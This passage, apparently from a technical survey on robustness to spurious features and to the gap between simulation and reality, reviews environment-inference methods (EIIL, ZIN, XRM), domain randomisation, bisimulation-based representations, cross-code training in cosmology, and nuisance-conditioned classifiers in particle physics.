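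EIIL also helped on less artificial data. Waterbirds is a set of bird photographs pasted onto backgrounds, with most waterbirds on water and most landbirds on land. Creager and colleagues combined the inferred environments with GroupDRO, a method that minimises the loss on the worst group. Accuracy on the worst combination of bird and background rose from 60.3% to 78.7%, while average accuracy fell by 0.4 points. With the true groups, GroupDRO reached 84.6% on the same worst-case measure. Inferring environments worked better with a reference model that had not finished training, probably because networks learn the background first.

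This success depends on what the reference model has learned. Creager and colleagues varied the share of wrong labels in Coloured MNIST, which changes how well shape predicts the label. With more than 20% wrong labels, colour was the better predictor and EIIL matched or beat IRM. With less than 10%, the reference model learned shape instead, so EIIL grouped the images by whether shape predicted the label correctly, and its accuracy fell sharply, while ERM did well. With a hand-coded reference model that used only colour, EIIL worked at every noise level, but building that model requires knowing the nuisance. The paper leaves open how to choose a reference model in general.

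Lin and colleagues directly tested another failure that the two-world argument predicts. They built a version of Coloured MNIST in which colour determines the label, apart from noise, and shape is the spurious feature. Its pooled statistics match those of the original. The table gives accuracy on test images where the spurious feature agrees with the label in only 10% of cases.

| Method | Shape is stable | Colour is stable |
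|---|---|---|
| ERM | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| EIIL | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM with environment labels | 66.4% | 84.7% |
| ERM on the stable feature alone | 72.1% | 85.0% |

Nothing in EIIL's training data distinguished the two cases, so it had to learn the same thing in both, and it learned shape. Only IRM, which had the environment labels, did well in both.

One could run EIIL on jets simulated with Pythia alone. For a quark–gluon tagger, the reference model would probably rely on the number of particles in each jet, and EIIL would separate jets where this number is typical of the class from those where it isn't. The new tagger would then depend less on the number. That might help if Pythia models the number badly, but EIIL would group the jets the same way if Pythia modelled it perfectly, and the tagger would then lose its best feature without any benefit.

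### Using time or place to form environments

Another difficulty is that EIIL allows the grouping to depend on the label, which can make every feature look unstable. Suppose all positive examples go into one environment and all negative ones into the other. The label is then always positive in the first environment and never in the second, whatever a feature's value. Lin and colleagues prove that groupings free to depend on the label break a condition that their guarantee requires. Some such groupings work well, as on Coloured MNIST, but there is no general guarantee.

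Their own method, ZIN, allows the grouping to depend only on an auxiliary variable $T$, such as the time or place at which someone collected the example. A small network $\rho$ turns $T$ into degrees of membership in $K$ environments. The objective is

$$\min_{\Phi,\,w}\ \max_{\rho,\,w_1,\dots,w_K}\ L(w \circ \Phi) + \lambda \sum_{k=1}^{K} \left[ L_k(w \circ \Phi) - L_k(w_k \circ \Phi) \right],$$

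where $L_k$ weights each example's loss by its membership in environment $k$. The bracket is the improvement that environment $k$ would get from a predictor of its own. If one predictor is optimal everywhere, it is zero. The maximisation searches for the grouping that makes this improvement largest, while the minimisation searches for a representation that leaves little to improve under any grouping. Unlike EIIL, ZIN learns the grouping and the representation jointly.

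For $T$ to be useful, it has to satisfy two conditions.

- *It must preserve the stable relation.* Once the stable features $X_v$ are known, no grouping based on $T$ may provide further information about the label: $H(Y \mid X_v, \rho(T)) = H(Y \mid X_v)$ for every $\rho$.
- *It must expose every spurious feature.* For each spurious feature $X_s$ there must be some grouping that changes its relation to the label: $H(Y \mid X_s) - H(Y \mid X_s, \rho(T)) \ge C$ for some $C > 0$.

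Lin and colleagues prove that these conditions suffice when the task is to select features from a list, given a flexible enough predictor, a suitable $\lambda$ and some technical assumptions. One of these assumptions is that adding another feature can't cancel the penalty for a spurious one. Both conditions are also necessary. If $T$ contains extra information about the label, ZIN discards some of the stable features, and if $T$ fails to expose a spurious feature, ZIN keeps that feature. Lin and colleagues extend the guarantee to linear mixtures of features but not to general non-linear representations.

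Suppose the environments in the two-world example are the first and second halves of a year, and $T$ is the date. Splitting the data at midyear changes how well $X_2$ predicts the label in world A, but not how well $X_1$ does. In world B the reverse is true, so the date resolves the ambiguity. The penalty is small, though. In world A, if both features are used, fitting separate predictors for the two halves reduces the loss by only about 0.012 bits, while dropping $X_2$ raises it by 0.30 bits. So $\lambda$ must exceed about 24 before the stable solution has the lower objective. If the examples have been shuffled and $T$ is only their position in the file, no grouping by $T$ reveals which feature is unstable, and ZIN uses both features, as ERM would.

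In a simulated version of this situation, the stable feature matched the label in 90% of cases, while the spurious one matched it in 99.9% in the first half of the period and 70% in the second. Worst-case test accuracy was 57.3% for ERM, 16.8% for EIIL, 85.4% for ZIN and 85.5% for IRM when given the true environments.

The results on real data depended on the choice of $T$. On CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, the task was to detect smiles in a sample where smiling correlated with gender. ZIN had no gender labels but could use other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore glasses. With one annotation, its worst-case accuracy was 47.6%, no better than ERM. It rose to 63.5% with four annotations and 67.3% with seven, while IRM with gender labels reached 75.0%. Some of the seven annotations presumably correlate with gender.

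Another task was to classify land cover in Africa from satellite data after training on other regions. ERM was right in 58.3% of cases. ZIN was right in 66.1% with location as $T$ and 62.5% with climate variables as $T$. Lin and colleagues say ZIN did worse with climate variables because climate itself helps predict what grows somewhere, which violates the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8%, so its assumption about the reference model may have been roughly true for these data.

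Given labelled real data, a particle physicist could use the date of a collision or the region of the detector as $T$, which might expose features that change as the detector ages or differ between its parts. An error in a hadronisation model is harder to expose because nothing recorded with the simulated jets varies with it. The second condition therefore fails, and the tagger keeps whatever feature the error has distorted.

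### Twin networks that amplify the easy feature

Environment inference methods have often needed environment labels to decide how long to train the reference model and which settings to use. *Discovering Environments with XRM* (Pezeshki, Bouchacourt and colleagues, 2023) reports that EIIL, one such method, had a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% on Waterbirds and 77.8% on CelebA when the validation data had environment labels. Without those labels, its accuracy was 64.5% and 41.7%.

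Their method, cross-risk minimisation (XRM), avoids this requirement by making the reference models rely on the spurious feature as heavily as possible.

1. Split the training data at random into two halves and train a separate classifier, or "twin", on each.
2. At every step, let each twin predict the labels of the half it doesn't train on. If its predicted class has probability $p$ and there are $c$ classes, replace the example's label with that class with probability $(p - 1/c)\,c/(c-1)$.
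3. Continue until training converges. Among different settings, choose the one that ends with the most changed labels.
4. Put an example into environment 2 if either twin gets its original label wrong, and into environment 1 otherwise.

With two classes, a prediction made with 90% confidence replaces the label with probability 0.8, while one made with 50% confidence never replaces it. Confident mistakes on examples a twin hasn't trained on often come from a feature that is easy to learn but sometimes misleading. Replacing the labels makes these examples agree with the feature, so the other twin also learns to rely on it. By the end, the mistakes should fall mainly on examples where the feature suggests the wrong label. Each example is outside one twin's training half, so that twin can't get it right by memorising it.

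Pezeshki and colleagues combined the environments inferred by XRM with GroupDRO on seven datasets. In the version published in 2024, worst-group accuracy averaged 61.6% without environment labels, 70.1% with human labels and 78.1% with XRM. XRM's lead over human labels comes entirely from Coloured MNIST, where it reached 69.7% and human labels 10.1%. Colour is the better predictor in all of that dataset's original environments, so optimising for the worst group doesn't discourage the model from using it. On the other six datasets, XRM roughly equals human labels, with averages of 70.3% without labels, 80.1% with human labels and 79.5% with XRM. BAM, which also needs no environment labels, averaged 79.8% on four of the datasets, compared with 80.4% for XRM.

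The evidence from natural groupings is weaker. On five datasets from the DomainBed benchmark, where the test data come from a separate environment, ERM averaged 61.1% accuracy. CORAL, a method that uses environment labels, averaged 64.2% with human labels and 62.8% with labels from XRM. Most of the gain from human labels, and about half of the gain from XRM labels, came from a single dataset.

XRM assumes that the feature a network learns fastest is spurious. To test what happens when this assumption fails, Pezeshki and colleagues made four versions of Coloured MNIST, varying whether the stable feature was shape or colour and whether it was the stronger or weaker predictor in training.

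| Agreement with the label in training | Stable feature | ERM | XRM with GroupDRO | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Shape | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape 75%, colour 85% | Colour | 85% | 57% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Shape | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Shape 85%, colour 75% | Colour | 75% | 40% | 75% |

The first two rows have the same pooled data, as do the last two, so each pair is a two-world example. XRM did better than ERM whenever shape was stable, even where shape was also the better predictor, because colour is still easier to learn. XRM did worse whenever colour was stable. Pezeshki and colleagues acknowledge that a user can't tell from training data alone whether to choose ERM or XRM.

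The inferred groups may still help people find nuisances that nobody has listed. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs without environment labels, the planes that the twins classified correctly were mostly against blue sky and the deer mostly against green landscapes, while the misclassified ones were less typical. A person who compares the two groups can decide whether the background should count. A physicist could inspect a tagger's atypical jets in the same way and use knowledge of physics to judge which features to trust. But a jet that is typical in Pythia may still be unlike any real jet, and regrouping Pythia's own output would not reveal that.

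## Training across randomised and independently written simulators

Running a simulator again with different settings adds new information, whereas regrouping its existing output does not. *Domain randomisation* is the simplest way to get this information into training. Someone chooses a range for each setting, the program draws new values at random for each training example or episode, and the model trains on the mixture by ERM. The model is then used on real inputs without further training. The method uses no adversary, penalty or environment label. It is most common in robotics, where real data are slow to collect and a robot that learns by trial and error can do damage.

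Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017), in *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, trained a network to locate an object on a table from a single webcam image. Their simulated scenes didn't look realistic. Every surface, including the floor and the robot, had a random plain colour, gradient or checkerboard pattern. Each image also had its own lights, up to ten distracting objects, and its own camera position within a 10 × 5 × 10 cm box. They reasoned that if the simulated images varied enough, the network might treat real images as just another variation.

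On 480 photographs of eight simple shapes, the average error was about 1.5 cm, which was accurate enough to guide a robot's grasp on a cluttered table. The error in simulation was only 0.3 to 0.5 cm, and Tobin and colleagues describe the network as overfitted to the simulated data. Accuracy on the photographs depended at least somewhat on the number of images, the number of textures, the distractors and the camera positions. The researchers did not vary the height of the table, because a single uncalibrated camera gives too little information about depth. A table of a different height would therefore have been an unlisted nuisance.

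Robot systems now combine randomisation with other techniques. *BIFROST* (Deng and Hanna, 2026) describes three strategies for training a *policy*, the rule that chooses a robot's actions, in simulation. Engineers can measure the real robot and tune the simulator to match it. They can randomise the physics, the images or both. They can also train a "teacher" policy on information that only the simulator has, such as exact positions and contact forces, then train a "student" policy to imitate it using only the robot's own sensors.

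### A guarantee if reality is among the simulations

Chen, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer*, prove conditions under which randomisation works. They treat the simulator as a set of $M$ possible worlds with the same states, actions and rewards. The worlds differ only in how actions change the state, for instance because friction differs. One of them is the real world, but nobody knows which. Each training episode takes place in a randomly drawn world and lasts $H$ steps, and training finds the policy $\pi$ with the highest average reward over all the worlds. The *sim-to-real gap* is the reward this policy loses in the real world compared with the best policy for that world:

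$$\text{Gap}(\pi) = V^*_{\text{real}} - V^{\pi}_{\text{real}}.$$

If each step earns between 0 and 1, the gap can't exceed $H$. Chen and colleagues prove that it is at most of order

$$D\sqrt{M^3 H \log(MH)},$$

where $D$ limits the average number of steps needed to get from any state to any other. Apart from the logarithm, the loss per step therefore shrinks like $1/\sqrt{H}$ as episodes get longer. If any two worlds differ clearly in the outcome of at least one action, the gap grows even more slowly, with a power of $\log H$.

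For the central step of the proof, suppose some policy loses at most $C$ in every world. The policy from randomised training has the highest average reward, so its average loss is also at most $C$, and its losses over all $M$ worlds sum to at most $MC$. No loss is negative, so the gap, which is this policy's loss in the real world, is at most $MC$.

The policy needs a memory to keep $C$ small. Suppose a robot has to push blocks, and friction differs between worlds. A policy that remembers how far a block slid after the first few pushes can adjust its force. One that receives only the current image must use a force that works tolerably on average, and in the worst case its loss per step never shrinks. In practice, engineers use recurrent networks, which retain information from earlier steps. Such a policy estimates friction and acts on the estimate, whereas an invariant representation would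 ignore friction.

The guarantee assumes that reality is one of the simulated worlds. If it isn't, the loss in the real world isn't part of the sum, and the guarantee doesn't limit it. A range of friction values may well include the friction of a real table, but it can't include structural differences, such as the play in the gears, wear, and bending parts that Tobin and colleagues list as missing from the physics simulators of their time. Chen and colleagues also assume that training finds the best possible policy, which real training may not do.

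### What wider ranges cost

The obvious response is to make the ranges wider, so that they are more likely to include reality. Chen and colleagues' bound for continuous settings shows a possible cost. Let $p$ be the probability that a randomly drawn world lies within a distance $\epsilon$ of the real one, and let $L$ measure how fast the policy's reward changes with that distance. The gap is then at most

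$$\frac{C}{p} + L\epsilon.$$

If a tenth of one setting's range is close enough to reality, $p$ is 0.1. With six independent settings like this, $p$ is one in a million, and doubling all six ranges divides it by 64. The gap can't exceed $H$ anyway, so a bound this loose guarantees nothing, though a policy may still do well.

Widening the training range can also directly reduce the accuracy of a policy without memory. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the best pushing force equals the friction, and the loss is the squared difference between the force applied and the friction. If training draws friction evenly between 0.4 and 0.6, the best fixed force is 0.5. Widening the range to between 0.4 and 1.2 raises that force to 0.8. The loss then rises from 0 to 0.09 on a real surface with friction 0.5, as the engineers originally expected, but falls from 0.16 to 0.01 on one with an unexpected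 friction of 0.9.

Mozifian, Zhang and colleagues (2020) warn in *Intervention Design for Effective Sim2Real Transfer* that varying irrelevant factors, or varying the right ones too much or too little, can hurt performance on the real robot. The variations don't have to be realistic. A simulated table can have a texture that no real table has, because texture only has to vary in training, as it does in reality. But changes in appearance must not affect the reward or the dynamics. If the task is to reach a red target, randomising the target's colour makes the images inconsistent with the reward.

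Mozifian and colleagues also state a theorem about how much variation is enough. If the reward is a linear function of the variables that describe the world, plus Gaussian noise, and training includes a deliberate change to each variable, one can identify from the data which variables cause the reward. But changing each variable requires a complete list of them. They report that randomisation transferred better, both between simulators and to a real robot arm, when they added an explicit objective for invariance. Their main invariance objective was based on bisimulation.

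### Bisimulation

*Bisimulation* defines what a representation should keep, so nobody has to list the nuisances. Two states are bisimilar if every action earns the same reward in both and leads, with the same probabilities, to states that are also bisimilar. Clouds above a motorway change a self-driving car's camera image but don't affect its reward or where it goes next, so two states that differ only in their clouds are bisimilar.

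Exact equality is too strict for continuous states, so researchers use a distance:

$$d(s_i,s_j) = \max_a \left[(1-c)\,|R(s_i,a)-R(s_j,a)| + c\,W_1\big(P(\cdot \mid s_i,a),P(\cdot \mid s_j,a)\big)\right].$$

Here $R$ is the reward for action $a$, $P$ is the distribution of the next state, and $c$ is a weight between 0 and 1. $W_1$ is the Wasserstein distance between the two distributions. The definition is recursive because $W_1$ uses $d$ to measure how far the probability moves.

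Zhang, McAllister and colleagues (2020), in *Learning Invariant Representations for Reinforcement Learning without Reconstruction*, train an encoder whose representations are as far apart as the states' behaviour is different. They draw random pairs of states from the robot's experience, with representations $z$ and rewards $r$, and minimise

$$\left(\|z_i-z_j\|_1 - |r_i-r_j| - \gamma\, W_2\big(\hat P(\cdot \mid z_i,a_i),\hat P(\cdot \mid z_j,a_j)\big)\right)^2.$$

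$\hat P$ is a learned model that predicts the next representation as a Gaussian distribution, and $\gamma$ is a discount factor slightly below 1. The method uses $W_2$, a variant of the Wasserstein distance, because it has a simple formula for Gaussians. Training alternates between updating the policy, the encoder and the predictive model.

The discount removes the clouds from the representation. Suppose two images differ only in clouds and have equal rewards, and their representations are a distance of 1 apart. If the clouds persist, the predicted next representations are also about 1 apart, so with $\gamma=0.99$ the target distance is about 0.99. Once training has reduced the distance to 0.99, the target falls to about 0.98, and so on towards zero. But two images with rewards of 1 and 0 have a target distance of at least 1.

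Zhang and colleagues tested the method on simulated robots with natural videos playing in the background, and on a simulated motorway drive. The method was substantially more robust to distractions than methods that reconstruct the image or use a contrastive loss. They point out that a contrastive method that predicts the future is trained to capture everything predictable, whether or not the task needs it.

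### Bisimulation without rewards

Rewards tie a representation to one task. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, therefore leave them out. They start from a *joint-embedding predictive architecture* (JEPA), a network that learns to predict the representation of the next image instead of its pixels. Such a network can achieve a low loss by encoding the background, because a background that hardly changes is easy to predict. Toso and colleagues take features from a frozen, pretrained image network called DINOv2 and compress them into a smaller representation $w$. Along with the usual prediction loss, they minimise

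$$\left(\|w-w'\|_2 - \gamma\,\|T(w,a)-T(w',a')\|_2\right)^2,$$

where $T$ predicts the next representation, and the two states come from different recordings.

Without rewards, however, nothing forces any two states to have different representations. Every distance should equal $\gamma$ times a distance one step later, and because $\gamma$ is less than 1, the only bounded solution is zero everywhere. Giving every image the same representation would therefore satisfy the loss. Toso and colleagues prevent this by adding a term that forces the representation to vary. They had noticed that the direction in which DINOv2's features vary most encodes mainly the background and layout, so they require variation only in the other directions. The method therefore does assume which feature is the nuisance. Toso and colleagues acknowledge that when the background isn't concentrated in one direction, bisimulation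 alone reduces its influence only partially.

They compared the method with DINO-WM, a model that plans with the full DINOv2 features, and with a version of DINO-WM trained with domain randomisation, which altered background colours and gradients in 40% of the training data. The task was to navigate a simulated maze. The drops in the table are relative to each model's own success rate with the original background.

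| Method | Success, original background | Average drop over five visual changes | Drop, large colour gradient |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINO-WM | 80% | 21.5% | 40% |
| DINO-WM with domain randomisation | 82% | 7.8% | 22% |
| JEPA-Bisim | 78% | −3.1% | 0% |

Randomisation protected the model completely against the milder background changes, but not against the large gradient, which was outside its training range. It did not measurably lower the success rate with the original background. The success rates are rough because each comes from 50 attempts, so one attempt changes the rate by two percentage points.

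On a simulated block-pushing task with only 1,000 training samples, JEPA-Bisim succeeded less often than DINO-WM with the original background (36% against 48%). Visual changes reduced JEPA-Bisim's success rate by an average of 7.8%, to about 33%, and DINO-WM's by 47.6%, to about 25%. Much of JEPA-Bisim's robustness seems to depend on the pretrained features, since its average drop in the maze was 29.4% with an image encoder trained from scratch. All these tests changed only the appearance of a simulated world, not its dynamics, so they don't show whether the method can handle a simulator with the wrong physics.

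### Matching simulated and real trajectories

Deng and Hanna's method, BIFROST, addresses differences in both images and physics, but it needs data from the target. It works as follows.

1. Record the real robot's observations, actions and rewards.
2. Put the simulator into the same visible starting configuration and replay the same actions. Each real segment now has a simulated partner, much like a positive pair in contrastive pretraining.
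3. Train one encoder on the histories of observations and actions from both sides. One loss rewards accurate prediction of the real reward from either partner's representation, and another rewards accurate prediction of the next representation. A third reduces the Wasserstein distance between the partners' predicted next representations.
4. Freeze the encoder, train a policy on its representations in the simulator, and run that policy on the real robot without changes.

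Deng and Hanna used 200 target trajectories for each task. The two maze tasks in the table transfer a policy from one simulator to another, and the other two use a real, low-cost robot arm. BDA is an older method that adapts images and dynamics separately.

| Method | Maze seen from above, success | Maze seen by the robot, success | Pushing a block (real), success | Moving to a pose (real), joint error |
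|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulator only | 19% | 3% | 18% | 10.4° |
| Target data only | 46% | 16% | 25% | 9.2° |
| BDA | 67% | 34% | 42% | 8.2° |
| BIFROST | 68% | 50% | 50% | 7.6° |

BIFROST also did better on all four tasks than two methods that pool simulated and target data without aligning them. Its lead over BDA was clearest in the maze seen by the robot, where the two simulators differ in both images and physics. The real-arm results come from three training runs per method, and success rates for pushing varied by 7 to 9 points between runs, so an 8-point lead is weak evidence. Deng and Hanna didn't compare BIFROST with domain randomisation, which they consider complementary because it uses no target data.

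The results depended on how alignment was measured. When Deng and Hanna matched only the means of the predicted representations, the policy's return rose from 0.47 to 0.51 in the original simulator but fell from 0.25 to 0.13 in the target. They suspect that the predicted variances still encoded which simulator the data came from. Elazar and Goldberg found similar leakage when an adversary failed to detect information that remained in the representation.

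Because the pairs include real data, BIFROST can learn to ignore differences between simulation and reality that nobody has named. But as with contrastive pretraining, nothing teaches the encoder to ignore changes in a condition that was the same in every recording, such as the room's lighting. Deng and Hanna also describe a problem with grasping. The real gripper may hold an object where the simulated one slips. The two segments then have different outcomes, but the alignment loss still pulls their representations together, which makes the training signal harmful.

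### When a distractor predicts the reward

Bisimulation can fail even without such mismatches if a distractor is linked to the reward. Suppose a robot gets a reward of 1 at its goal and 0 elsewhere, and in every training run a lamp in the background switches on when it arrives. The lamp is then on exactly when the reward is 1, so the encoder can satisfy the reward term by encoding only the lamp. The policy may then not recognise the goal in a room without the lamp. If training included some arrivals with the lamp off, the loss would draw the representations of lit and unlit arrivals together. Leaving out the reward doesn't necessarily help, because the robot's movements also predict when the lamp comes on.

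A simulator with faulty physics creates a similar problem. Bisimulation removes the need to list irrelevant details of appearance, but it keeps whatever predicts rewards and dynamics in the training data. If simulated blocks slide according to a wrong law of friction, bisimulation keeps features that matter only under that law.

### Four codes for the same universe

Training on a second simulator with different physics can expose faults in the first simulator's physics. Cosmologists have several such simulators to choose from. Their simulations model dark matter and gas over volumes far too large to resolve individual stars and black holes, so they represent star formation, supernovae and black-hole growth with approximate recipes, called *subgrid physics*, which differ between codes.

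The CAMELS project has run thousands of simulations with several codes. *Towards Robustness Across Cosmological Simulation Models IllustrisTNG, SIMBA, Astrid, and Eagle* (Jo, Genel and colleagues, 2025) uses 1,000 simulations from each of the four codes named in its title. Six parameters vary across each code's simulations. Two are cosmological parameters. $\Omega_m$, the density of matter, ranges from 0.1 to 0.5, and $\sigma_8$, which measures how strongly matter clumps together, ranges from 0.6 to 1.0. The other four change how supernovae and black holes affect the surrounding gas, by a factor of up to four in either direction.

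Changing these parameters doesn't turn one code into another, because the codes differ in structure. One parameter scales the energy of supernova winds in IllustrisTNG but the amount of gas the winds carry in SIMBA. Newly formed black holes are 80 times as heavy in IllustrisTNG as in SIMBA, and the two codes use different rules for how black holes take in gas.

The codes are not completely independent, although separate groups developed them. IllustrisTNG and ASTRID take their treatment of star formation from the same 2003 paper. The maps for all four codes also use the same formula for how dense hydrogen shields itself from radiation. If that formula is wrong, comparing the codes won't reveal it.

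Jo and colleagues trained networks to estimate $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ from maps of neutral hydrogen, with 15,000 maps for each code. An encoder computes a representation of the map, one network estimates the two parameters from it, and an adversary tries to identify the code. The loss for everything except the adversary is

$$J - \beta H + \kappa I,$$

where $J$ measures errors in the estimates and their stated uncertainties, $H$ is the adversary's loss, and $I$ is the information that the representation contains about the map. The method thus combines adversarial removal with an information bottleneck. It aims for marginal invariance, which is reasonable here because $\Omega_m$ and $\sigma_8$ cover the same ranges in every code.

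Jo and colleagues trained on IllustrisTNG and SIMBA and held out ASTRID and EAGLE for testing. A classifier could tell from the representation which training simulator a map came from with an AUC of 0.97 without the adversary and bottleneck, and 0.53, close to guessing, with them. The table shows relative errors on the held-out simulators without and with the adversary and bottleneck, both for the pair of networks they selected for accuracy on the training simulators and for the average over many networks.

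| Held-out code and parameter | Selected networks | Average over many networks |
|---|---|---|
| ASTRID, $\Omega_m$ | 14.1%, about 11% | 15.7 ± 2.8%, 14.1 ± 2.6% |
| EAGLE, $\Omega_m$ | 18.3%, about 16% | 16.9 ± 2.0%, 17.9 ± 2.4% |
| ASTRID, $\sigma_8$ | 20.2%, about 11% | 14.5 ± 1.9%, 12.8 ± 0.5% |
| EAGLE, $\sigma_8$ | 12.9%, about 9% | 12.7 ± 1.0%, 11.8 ± 1.0% |

With the penalties, the selected networks improved on every measure outside the training codes, and the paper's summary emphasises those gains. The average gains were smaller, and the average error for $\Omega_m$ on EAGLE increased. The largest gain, for $\sigma_8$ on ASTRID, is so large partly because the selected network without the penalties was much worse than average there. On the training codes, the penalties raised the selected networks' errors for $\sigma_8$ from 4.2% and 4.9% to 7.4% and 7.9%.

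Always guessing 0.8, the middle of the range, would give an average relative error of about 13% for $\sigma_8$. On the held-out codes, the average network did hardly better than that, with or without the penalties. The estimates of $\Omega_m$ were far more informative, since guessing the middle of its range would give an error of about 44%. Jo and colleagues also report that the average bias in $\sigma_8$ fell by a factor of four or more on both held-out codes. This reduction matters if the estimates still follow the true values, as they did to some extent for the selected network, but a constant guess of 0.8 would also have little average bias.

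Choosing the strength of the penalties is also difficult. As Jo and colleagues increased $\beta$ and $\kappa$, errors on the training codes only grew, while errors on the held-out codes fell and then rose again. The turning point therefore can't be found from the training codes alone. Results on the held-out codes also varied considerably between networks that did equally well on the training codes, which Jo and colleagues attribute to randomness in which shared features each network learns.

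Codes that produce similar maps are not necessarily good substitutes for each other. Jo and colleagues trained networks without the adversary on every pair of codes and tested how well a classifier could tell the two apart. The AUC was between 0.57 and 0.59 for pairs among IllustrisTNG, ASTRID and EAGLE, and between 0.81 and 0.83 for pairs that included SIMBA, which has much more ionised diffuse gas. Yet EAGLE, which is hard to distinguish from IllustrisTNG, had the largest average errors for $\Omega_m$. Jo and colleagues explain that identifying a code depends on what individual maps look like, while estimating a parameter depends on how the maps change with that parameter. In the terms used earlier, similar representations don't guarantee predictive invariance.

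### Varying the parameters and varying the code

The networks without an adversary had already trained on 1,000 combinations of parameters in each of two codes, with some feedback strengths varying sixteenfold. The selected network still had errors about 3.5 times as large on the held-out codes as on the training codes. Varying a code's parameters had helped it generalise to other settings of that code, but much less to other codes. Training on two codes allowed the adversary to remove the differences between them almost completely from the representation. The gains on the held-out codes, ASTRID and EAGLE, were modest and uneven. This resembles Ghosh and Nachman's result with Sherpa, though here the held-out codes did benefit somewhat.

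An earlier CAMELS result suggests that varying parameters can sometimes be enough. In 2023, de Santi and colleagues trained each network on galaxies from a single code, and only the network trained on ASTRID transferred to the other codes. They attributed this to the wide range of galaxy counts in ASTRID's simulations. If they are right, its training data already covered the other codes' galaxy counts, though not their subgrid physics.

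So the number of codes may matter less than whether the training data cover the quantities that differ between codes. Varying a code's parameters can provide that coverage if it changes those quantities enough, as it apparently did for galaxy counts in ASTRID. If it doesn't, widening the parameter ranges won't help, and only a code with different physics can supply the missing variation. Researchers can check the range of a known quantity, such as the number of galaxies, before training, but they can't check a difference that nobody has identified.

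## Keeping information about the nuisance

A robot that estimates friction and adjusts its push can do better than one that has learned to ignore friction. In *Uncertainty Aware Learning for High Energy Physics*, Ghosh, Nachman and Whiteson (2021) apply the same reasoning to particle physics. They advocate a classifier that depends on the nuisance as fully as possible, rather than one trained adversarially to remove it, and an analysis that estimates the nuisance from the data. An invariant classifier has to give up features that the nuisance affects, even if those features would be very useful when the nuisance's value is known.

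### A threshold that moves with the calibration

Suppose a detector measures one energy for each event. In this invented example, background events have true energies around 40 GeV and signal events around 60 GeV, both with a standard deviation of 5 GeV, and the two classes are equally common. The detector multiplies every energy by a calibration factor $c$, which should be 1 but can drift. The best threshold is halfway between the two class means, at $50c$.

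| Calibration c | Errors with threshold fixed at 50 GeV | Adjusted threshold | Errors with adjusted threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.1%, 18.7% | 45 GeV | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| 1.0 | 2.3%, 2.3% | 50 GeV | 2.3%, 2.3% |
| 1.1 | 13.8%, 0.2% | 55 GeV | 2.3%, 2.3% |

Choosing a different fixed threshold doesn't help much. With a threshold of 49.5 GeV, the error rate is 8% at both ends of the range. A score with the same distribution at every calibration would be even worse, because it couldn't depend on the energy, its only input.

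A single event provides little information about $c$. A reading of 52 GeV could be signal in a detector that reads low or background in one that reads high. But all events from the same period share the same $c$, and their average measured energy is $50c$, so an average of 55 GeV implies that $c$ is 1.1. With 1,000 events this estimate is accurate to about 0.7%. The adjusted threshold then has nearly the same error rates at every calibration. In this case, using the nuisance provides the stability that invariance is meant to provide, without reducing accuracy.

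### Conditioning and profiling

With dozens of inputs, nobody can write down how the best decision depends on the nuisance, so a network has to learn it. Ghosh and colleagues simulate events at many values of the nuisance $\nu$ and give the network that value as an extra input. With ideal training, its score for an event $x$ is

$$s(x,\nu) = \frac{p(x \mid \text{signal},\nu)}{p(x \mid \text{signal},\nu) + p(x \mid \text{background},\nu)}.$$

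In real data $\nu$ is unknown, so the analysis fits it. The aim is to measure the *signal strength* $\mu$, the amount of signal relative to what the theory predicts.

1. Pick a candidate value of $\nu$, compute the scores of all observed events with it, and count the events $N_j(\nu)$ in each bin $j$ of a histogram.
2. Do the same with events simulated at that $\nu$. This gives the expected signal $s_j(\nu)$ and background $b_j(\nu)$ in each bin.
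3. For each $\mu$, calculate how probable the observed counts are, and reduce the result if $\nu$ is far from its nominal value $\nu_0$:

$$L(\mu,\nu) = \prod_j \text{Poisson}\big(N_j(\nu) \mid \mu s_j(\nu) + b_j(\nu)\big)\; e^{-(\nu-\nu_0)^2/2\sigma_\nu^2}.$$

4. Repeat for other values of $\nu$, and for each $\mu$ keep the largest result, $\max_\nu L(\mu,\nu)$.

Step 4 is called *profiling*. If the resulting curve falls steeply on both sides of its peak, the data determine $\mu$ precisely even though $\nu$ is uncertain. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider already profile nuisance parameters, but usually with a classifier whose scores stay fixed. Here the scores change with $\nu$, so each candidate value of $\nu$ is evaluated with the classifier best suited to it.

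### Comparison with adversarial training and augmentation

Ghosh and colleagues compared four classifiers. The first was trained only at the nominal value of the nuisance, and the second received the value as an input. The third was trained on data from a mixture of values, without the value as an input (augmentation), and the fourth was trained against an adversary.

The first test was deliberately unfavourable to invariance. Signal events centre on the point $(\cos\nu, \sin\nu)$ and background events on the opposite point, so changing $\nu$ rotates both classes around the origin. A classifier that is exactly invariant to $\nu$ can't separate them at all. The nominal classifier, which assumed $\nu=\pi/4$, had an AUC of 0.978 on data with that value and 0.924 on data with $\nu=\pi/2$. The classifier conditioned on $\nu$ had an AUC of 0.978 on both datasets when it received the correct value.

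When the fit also had to estimate $\nu$, the conditioned classifier again gave the most precise measurement of $\mu$ at $\nu=\pi/2$, and the other three did much worse. At $\nu=\pi/4$ the nominal classifier matched it, while augmentation and adversarial training were somewhat weaker. Ghosh and colleagues found no adversarial setting that worked well at both values. Augmentation's weakness is that it teaches the network the best average response, not the best response to any particular $\nu$.

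The other test used ATLAS simulations of Higgs bosons decaying into two tau leptons. The nuisance was the tau energy scale, nominally 1. At the nominal value, the ranking was the same as before. At scales of 0.8 and 1.1, the conditioned classifier matched networks trained specifically at those values, while the nominal classifier lost precision. Ghosh and colleagues show these results as curves and don't quote the uncertainties, so the size of the advantage is hard to judge.

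The comparison also favoured conditioning because the only nuisance, $\nu$, was a listed one. The "observed" events and the simulated histograms came from the same dataset, so the simulation described the data perfectly at the right $\nu$.

### The HiggsML uncertainty challenge

A public competition with six nuisance parameters gave a broader test. *FAIR Universe HiggsML Uncertainty Dataset and Competition* (Benato, Bhimji and colleagues, 2024) describes the task and the leading entries. Participants received simulated collisions with 28 features each, from a dataset of 280 million, and a program that could shift the data to match any values of the six parameters. They had to estimate the signal strength of Higgs bosons decaying to taus and give an interval that should contain the true value 68.27% of the time.

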